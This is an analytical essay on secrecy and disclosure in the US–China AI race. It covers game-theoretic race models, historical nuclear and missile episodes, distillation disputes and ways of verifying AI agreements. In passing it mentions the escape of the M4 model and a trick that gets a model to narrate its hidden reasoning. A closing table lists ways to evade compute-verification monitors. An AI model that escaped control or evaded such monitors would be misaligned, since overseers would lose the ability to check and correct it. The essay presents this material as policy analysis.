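Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader keeps safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard will therefore hold back as long as

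(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried to keep a safety level of 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.3. With enmity of 0.25, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

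Halving the enmity therefore improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Enmity between the United States and China would depend largely on what each expects the other to do with a powerful AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a narrow lead would not bring dominance, which implies that enmity should be lower than many officials think.

### When ignorance is safer

To compare different amounts of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

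Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the team already had a one-half chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when *es*/µ equals one half, so both teams choose a safety level of µ/(2*e*), capped at 1.

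If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by 1 + *e*, again capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
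| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case. At enmity 0.5, full openness is safer than private knowledge until µ reaches about 1.67, and more dangerous above that. In their abstract, they simplify their results to the conclusion that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

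The difference arises because disaster is likely when both teams are weak if knowledge is private, but when they are close in capability if it is public. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

Complete ignorance is also the least realistic case. Armstrong and colleagues defended assuming it in 2013 by pointing out that nobody then knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Developers now test their own models constantly and publish many of the scores, though they keep their newest models to themselves. Governments are therefore choosing between private and public knowledge, and in the model neither is better in every case.

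The risk also depends on the number of teams. With enmity of 0.5, µ of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams but 60 percent for five. A race between two countries with several leading companies each may be more like the race with five teams.

### Adding luck to the race

The highest score always wins in "Racing to the Precipice", but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the weaker side a chance. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, each state has a 50 percent chance whatever the lead. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50.

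More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, where a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Above that level, public knowledge is more dangerous.

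Disclosure helps when luck matters a lot or when it reveals a wide gap, since a state that sees it is far behind has little to gain by cutting corners. It does harm when a slight edge will decide the race and it reveals that the two states are close. An American lead of about six months looks more like the harmful case, though it is harder to say whether a slight edge would decide the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a slight edge to matter more as research becomes more predictable. They also cited a survey that put human-level AI decades away, which now looks much too slow. Their model therefore gives more reason to be careful about publishing exact capabilities now than it did in 2023.

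However, a state that learns it is far behind might not give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a state that trails a moderately hostile rival avoids a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

There is a little experimental evidence as well as mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, as did players whose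 opponents had just chosen it.

The two researchers had not planned to test for these effects, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered beforehand. All the players could follow the score, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made them play more safely. Still, the results are a reason not to count on a laggard becoming cautious when it learns how far behind it is.

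Neither theoretical model includes the possibility that a team learns techniques from what its rival discloses. If disclosure helped the trailing team cut the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level at enmity 0.5 would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 percent.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. A model in which each team chooses its safety level only once cannot represent a conditional pause like this, because no team can slow down in response to a rival doing so.

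*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. Disaster remains possible as long as either firm is advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both would rather stop than race to disaster, neither goes beyond a certain point. But if each learns this only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the risk of disaster continues. With a long enough delay, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

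In their numerical example, the critical delay averages 15 units of time, but this assumes a race so dangerous that disaster would strike after one unit on average. If the rate of disaster were 0.6 per unit instead of 1, their formula would allow an average delay of only 7 units. A less dangerous race gives each firm less reason to stop first, so firms need to get news of each other sooner.

Partial improvements in monitoring can make a race worse when trust is limited. Two firms could agree to stop on the same day even if each thinks the other may never stop. But if news travels fairly fast, each will be tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. The firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. With delays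 between 2.3 and 0.6 units, they race to disaster. Below 0.6, news is fast enough for one firm to risk stopping first. Better monitoring could therefore weaken an agreement that relied on a fixed date before it began to help.

The same economists changed the model after Amodei and others called for a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, matching the pace of safety research is stable and endless racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, which is an argument for sharing safety methods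 even during a race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide a new model for a while before releasing it. A firm that secretly breaks an understanding to slow down can then build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety research moves at half the developers' top speed, six months of secrecy gives that firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing outside evaluators inside companies, much as Amodei proposed in the first step of his plan. They wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

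Their results are consistent with those of Armstrong and colleagues. A one-time announcement that two rivals are level can frighten both, while steady information about whether each is keeping to a slower pace gives both a reason to keep to it. Governments that want restraint need this steady information much more than a ranking of each other's best models.

### What a safety warning gives away

A warning about a dangerous model reveals both the danger and the developer's progress. Defenders learned from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 that widely used software had serious flaws, and competitors learned how far Anthropic had got. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

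*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it, after which a rival decides whether to speed up. Proof of the danger makes speeding up less attractive to the rival, but a laboratory that finds such a danger is also more likely to be advanced, which makes catching up more urgent. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

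Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning's sender is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. A warning benefits its sender by 1 unit, the burden of preparing it is anywhere from 0 to 5 units, and a faster rival harms an advanced laboratory by 2 units and any other laboratory by 1. In equilibrium, advanced laboratories publish 10 percent of the time and the others 15 percent. Half of all warnings then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of all warnings.

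If a government doubles the reward for warning, the laboratories publish twice as many warnings, and the rival speeds up after half of them instead of a quarter. The number of accelerations therefore quadruples. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so someone who studied only the warnings would notice nothing wrong.

Ding does not conclude that laboratories should keep quiet. If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a smaller risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when that protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. This supports Elmgren and Koh's preference for keeping warnings between Washington and Beijing voluntary. Large rewards for reporting can lead a laboratory to publish even when the danger is greater than the protection. Ding also notes that news of progress discourages a rival that has no hope of catching up,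 instead of speeding it up.

### Why rivals misstate their strength

The rivals in these models either tell the truth or keep quiet, but governments can also bluff. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is destructive and there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. His first answer is that each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to misrepresent them. His second is that states often cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

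Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If the first state is strong, it has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects 50 from a war. If it is weak, it has a 40 percent chance and expects 30. The second state could offer 50, which either type would accept, and keep 50 for itself. Or it could offer 30, which only a weak state would accept. The low offer leaves the second state with 70 if its rival is weak, but leads to a war from which it expects 30 if its rival is strong. It will make the low offer whenever it thinks its rival is more likely to be weak than strong, and will sometimes end up in a war that an offer of 50 would have prevented.

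The first state could prevent this by truthfully saying that it is strong. But a weak state would say the same to get the better offer, so talk alone conveys nothing useful, as Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* explains.

A country with a large lead in AI may hide it because the news could prompt its rival to speed up, steal the model or, if it takes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice, sabotage the data centre. A country with a small lead may exaggerate it. If the laggard in the first worked example believed the lead was 0.4 instead of 0.2, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8 without losing.

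A laggard might exaggerate its progress to get better terms in a negotiation. If Washington offered chips in return for a halt, for example, Beijing would have reason to seem close to a breakthrough, since halting advanced work is worth more. But a laggard that plans to overtake the leader would rather look weak, so that the leader does not respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on arms races in which states with a reputation for weakness build weapons in secret before they negotiate.

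An American negotiator who hears that China is far behind cannot tell whether the claim is true or meant to avoid attention or make Washington complacent. A Chinese negotiator has the same difficulty judging American claims of a commanding lead. Published models are better evidence than statements because other people can test them, but a country may have stronger models it has not published. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would leave negotiators with worse information as their need for it grows.

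*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's answers to superintelligence. It argues that broken promises are a greater danger than hidden strength, because a state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may attack first. Better information would not remove that motive and might strengthen it by showing the weaker state how little time it had left to act.

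### The assumptions that matter most

"Racing to the Precipice" assumes that a race has one winner and that a laggard's AI is harmless. The escape of MiniMax's M4 makes the second assumption doubtful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the danger too, both states in the model cut their precautions further, because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. A race in which several countries can cause a disaster is therefore more dangerous than the first worked example suggests, whatever the countries know about each other.

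The warning against openness comes mainly from the assumption of a single round. Rivals that meet repeatedly can use what they learn to reward restraint. Governments do meet repeatedly, but a country that expected one breakthrough to settle everything would behave as if there were only one round. The case for openness is therefore stronger while both governments expect a long competition.

Every team in the model also knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates. Washington and Beijing don't know this, and they may learn more about the danger as well as about each other. In the earlier figures for a halt, evidence that raised both governments' estimates of the chance of extinction from 2 to 10 percent could slow the race, even if neither learned anything about the other's models. But knowing the danger does not always slow a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de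 Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Finally, the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that coordination could let the teams escape the race, and that the secrecy their model sometimes favours could make the necessary trust harder to build. Later work includes agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, on terms that both would rather keep than break, even without outside enforcement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead two countries to a moratorium.

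An agreement would have helped both sides in the first worked example. If the laggard promised not to overtake, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. The race would then be worth 0.8 to the leader instead of 0.4, and 0.4 to the laggard instead of 0.2. But the laggard could do even better by breaking its promise and winning with a safety level just under 0.6. The leader could accept the agreement only if it would discover a breach in time to cut its own precautions again, and to do that it would need to know what the laggard was building.

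## What secrecy has done in past and present races

Governments in earlier races seldom knew what their rivals were building, so they guessed. American leaders greatly overestimated their rivals twice in twenty years, fearing first a German atomic bomb that did not exist and then hundreds of Soviet missiles that Moscow had not built. Secrecy contributed to both mistakes. But public successes also made rivals hurry, sometimes more than secrecy did, and the AI race has had examples of both since January 2025.

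### When physicists stopped publishing

In December 1938, scientists in Germany found that a neutron could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted colleagues outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* that he nearly succeeded. By early April 1939, several American groups and some leading British physicists had agreed to cooperate. They would still send papers to journals, to prove who came first, but the journals would delay printing them.

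Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep quiet, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power research. A misleading American press release had also convinced him that the secret was out. On April 22, 1939, his group published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist soon warned his government, and German scientists wrote to two government offices. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

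Effective censorship came more than a year later. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to show a committee their papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks the committee was holding back every sensitive American result, without a government order. That spring, physicists had already suppressed a crucial measurement by Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore work in a reactor. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks the course of the war might have been different if Fermi had published. The episode is good evidence that secrecy can slow a rival.

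The Americans' silence about nuclear research also exposed their secret work. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

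Flyorov was right, but his letter probably made little difference to the timing. Soviet agents had obtained reports on British bomb research in 1941, and the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The Soviet programme stayed small during the war. Stalin gave it top priority only in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later.

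The American government itself soon gave up some of the secrecy. Six days after Hiroshima, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth that described the failed pact of 1939. In April 1946 the journal *Physical Review* printed many of the papers it had held back, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

### The German bomb

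Szilard also helped start the American programme by drafting the letter of August 2, 1939, in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. After war broke out that September, German physicists stopped publishing as well. American officials knew that Germany had uranium and excellent physicists, but they could not see how little it was doing with them. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of building a bomb in time for use in the war, while the United States began the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

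Secrecy caused haste here, since accurate information in 1942 would have removed the main reason to hurry. But the project did not slow down when the information came. In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the next month, but almost everybody else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb on July 16.

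By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, some of its leaders expected the bomb to give them more influence over the Soviet Union, and officials who had spent $2 billion in secret wanted a result that would justify the spending. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that in 1943 many of the scientists began to worry less about Germany and more about what would follow the war. If the same thing happens with AI, proof that China was not racing would encourage restraint much more early on than after American companies and agencies had found other reasons to continue.

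### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev then boasted that his factories were mass-producing such missiles. American spy planes could photograph only part of the country, so analysts could not count the missiles and instead estimated how many Soviet industry could make. In August 1958, they calculated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

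Satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and historians now think that about four were ready for use. Kennedy had already asked Congress for more missiles that spring, while Khrushchev was still hiding his country's weakness. Kennedy did not withdraw the request, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, which left the Soviet Union with a much stronger rival.

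Khrushchev's boasts would have been far less convincing without Sputnik, so the effects of Soviet secrecy and Soviet success are hard to separate. Revealing the truth didn't calm the weaker side either. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba, which many historians explain partly as an attempt to catch up cheaply.

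In these races, rivals mostly sped up soon after public successes, such as the French paper, Sputnik and Hiroshima. Secrecy did more to make their responses too large, because frightened officials planned for the worst case and did not undo their plans when they learned the truth.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and let anyone download it. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning that it would bring them forward. Chief executives rarely admit so openly to hurrying because of a competitor, and in this case the competitor had published its model.

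But the spending race began before R1. Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, the day after R1's release, and the companies involved had already been preparing the plan for some time.

DeepSeek was also less open about how it built its models than about the models themselves. It said that training V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many investors took this as the full cost of a frontier model, but it excluded earlier research and experiments. American agencies later called the figure misleading because it also left out the cost of data obtained from American models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs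 of OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. If he was right, DeepSeek's silence about its data made the shock larger.

After R1's release, Beijing became more guarded about its AI experts than about its models. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, because they worried that travellers might reveal confidential work or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. The advice was not a general ban, but it makes it harder for the two countries' experts to meet, and such meetings are one of the few ways for each side to learn how seriously the other takes safety.

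Beijing has drafted export controls but has not stopped companies from releasing models openly. DeepSeek and MiniMax recently placed limits on their strongest models, but they appear to have made that decision themselves.

### Models kept back

American developers have become more cautious about releasing their strongest models since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

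The American government holds models back too. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them, but did not make clear why it kept this quiet. His account for Axios relies on unnamed sources but is consistent with the delays officials imposed on OpenAI and Anthropic earlier that year.

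A Chinese analyst who judges the American lead from public models will therefore underestimate it by an unknown amount. One who knows about the hidden models may assume the worst, as American analysts did in 1958. There is no good public evidence that Chinese developers have sped up for this reason, and the public American models already give them enough reason to hurry.

Secrecy has also affected relations between allies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. According to that report, some British officials feared that American companies were falling in line with their government's protectionism. Chen and Li write for Global Times, which has an obvious interest in such a story, and Anthropic may have had other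 reasons. But if the officials were right, national rivalry prevented one of America's closest allies from testing the model's safety before release.

### The distillation dispute

American companies had been complaining for months that Chinese developers were training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Lawfare. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, so many could have passed for ordinary busy customers. The White House took up the complaint in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that models built this way might not stay competitive as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to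 steal AI secrets* (2026).

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claimed that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). SecureWorld reports that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that seemed to bring China close to the American frontier in July, and that MiniMax redirected its efforts to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

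Much of the distillers' effort went into recovering the models' reasoning. American developers usually hide the text a model writes while working out an answer, because another model can learn methods as well as facts from it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one workaround, in which the distillers asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

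The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence that the state had organised them.

Beijing rejected all of these claims. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese developers. Chen and Li wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence. That criticism is unfair, because the advisory lists models, dates and methods, but outsiders still can't tell how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own research.

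The dispute didn't prevent an agreement on AI. Trump and Xi set up their dialogue just over two weeks later. Its effect on what laboratories reveal may last longer. The agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, and not to tell them. Safety researchers and outside evaluators were supposed to get a warning. The Next Web objected that innocent customers would have no way of knowing their answers were worse.

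Such mistakes could be common. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector flags 90 percent of those accounts and 1 percent of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten of the people getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong.

The same measures would obstruct the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has described. A Chinese laboratory checking an American model for dangerous abilities would send many similar requests from linked accounts, as a distiller does. Unless the developer knew about the tests and trusted the testers, it might give them a deliberately weakened model, which would make their results wrong. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes safety research harder, because researchers read the reasoning for signs that the model intends to deceive its users.

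### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic explained both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because neither threatened any system in use.

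Anthropic was much less open on December 5, when it and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not identify the affected systems, the methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

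Officials and companies had already alarmed people by revealing only part of this. On December 2, the NSA called for much faster upgrades because of what AI companies had told it privately, but the agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply that week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) found in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

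According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been discussing the problem in private since the summer. He reported that the administration asked the laboratories to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all the laboratories did so. Two days later, the NSA was denying reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts may be true, because VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, and an office other than the NSA could have made it.

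Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should give defenders time to repair a system before publishing an attack on it. Goldwasser also argues that a pause would leave defenders ignorant without stopping an adversary, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

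The events support her, because two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, and a third could probably do the same. If the Americans found the weaknesses in the summer and Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, a Chinese team could find them early in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be finishing their own upgrades then, and most of the internet will take longer. A pause would gain time mainly if Chinese developers depended on stealing the work, which was apparently what the officials feared.

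Flyorov had to infer a secret project from missing articles, whereas a Chinese cryptographer can now read in a public statement that the weaknesses exist and that the newer standards don't share them. This narrows the search considerably. The companies could hardly avoid disclosing it, because people won't replace their encryption without being told that it is weak. So far the visible rush has been to improve defenses, and earlier upgrades will make everyone safer, including people in China.

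### Why developers and governments withhold

Companies and governments might withhold work for commercial advantage, to prevent misuse, to avoid regulation, or out of fear of a rival state. Observers can often tell these motives apart by who is allowed to see the work. A company worried about misuse will show a dangerous result to officials and defenders, while one that wants to avoid regulation will hide it from officials above all.

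| What they withheld | Best-supported motive | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Fear of a rival state | The physicists shared results privately outside the dictatorships |
| Soviet missile numbers | Fear of a rival state | Khrushchev boasted of strength while hiding weakness |
| OpenAI's full reasoning text | Commercial advantage | OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons in 2024 |
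| Hacking abilities of Mythos and Astra | Preventing misuse | Selected defenders and testers got access |
| Methods behind the December findings | Preventing misuse | The companies told the government and urged the public to upgrade |
| Chinese researchers' travel | Fear of a rival state | Officials reportedly worried about leaks and detentions |
| OpenAI's late incident reports | Unclear | Delay could protect the company from regulation or from embarrassment |

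Motives can overlap. A restricted release also brings publicity, which was Altman's complaint about Mythos. Fear of China drove at least some of the government's interest in the cryptography research, even if the companies were thinking mainly of criminals and other attackers.

Of the motives for secrecy, avoiding regulation has the weakest evidence. OpenAI took months to disclose some of its incidents, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had financial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for more regulation, and both promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government.

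Better relations between Washington and Beijing would reduce only the secrecy that comes from their fear of each other. OpenAI would still hide its models' reasoning from Anthropic, and no responsible company would publish a working attack on the internet's encryption. But neither government needs to know such things to be reassured. In 1958, an accurate count of Soviet missiles would have helped American officials far more than the design of one.

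## Whether compliance can be checked without giving away secrets

An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are and how an enemy might destroy them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring must be close enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring side a large military advantage. Sometimes no inspection can do both, so the two governments keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

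A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose one government has promised not to build a weapon. Cheating would cost it 1 and have a 20 percent chance of producing the weapon before the next check. The weapon is worth 30, so the expected gain from cheating is 5. The agreement saves the two governments a total of 10, which they divide. A government that cheats loses its share if monitors catch it or if it finishes the weapon, which reveals the cheating. If monitors have a chance *t* of catching an unfinished project, the probability of losing the share is 0.2 + 0.8*t*. The government will keep its promise only if its share multiplied by that probability is at least 5.

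| Chance that monitors catch an unfinished project | Smallest share that deters cheating | Left for the monitoring side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13.9 | Nothing, since the total is 10 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 |

If satellites and spies catch only one banned project in five, no division of the savings from an agreement prevents cheating. If inspections catch half of them, the monitoring side's share of the savings is 1.7, so it will keep the agreement only if the secrets its inspectors learn are worth less than 1.7 in a war or an arms race. If these inspections reveal secrets worth 1 and the strictest ones reveal secrets worth 5, the governments should choose the weaker inspections. If the secrets were worth 2 and 5 instead, no agreement would last, because even the weaker inspections would reveal secrets worth more than 1.7.

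Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Other countries took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them in order to watch Germany. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

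Inspections are riskier for an AI developer than for a missile base, because an inspector could carry out a model's weights on a few drives or memorise a training method. A list of data centres would also help a government deter its rival by threatening sabotage.

### The available methods

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared computing power as it claimed, and that it did no large-scale computing in secret. The working paper, from the American research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, three that use hardware and three that depend on people.

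Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access to data centres, which they think can often make up for missing technology. The table combines the methods from both papers.

| Method | What it measures | What it could reveal | How to evade it | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Number and location of chips | A site's layout, hardware and weak points | Smuggle chips to a hidden site | Works today, given access |
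| Location signals | Each chip's rough position | Little else | Steal the chip's secret key and answer from another machine | Needs new chips or an added processor |
| Security features in chips | The code and model a chip runs | Almost everything, unless the analysis is confidential | Have the supplier build in a backdoor | Basic versions are common; treaty use needs research |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Parts of the model and its training data | Disguise one job as another | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
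| Power meters and repeated calculations | Energy use, and whether a declared job gives the stated result | Code and data from the sampled jobs | Design data to fool the repeat | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
| Limits on connections | Traffic into and out of a group of chips | Very little | Train in ways that need less traffic | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Whatever staff let slip | Use a small, loyal team | Works today, with uncertain results |
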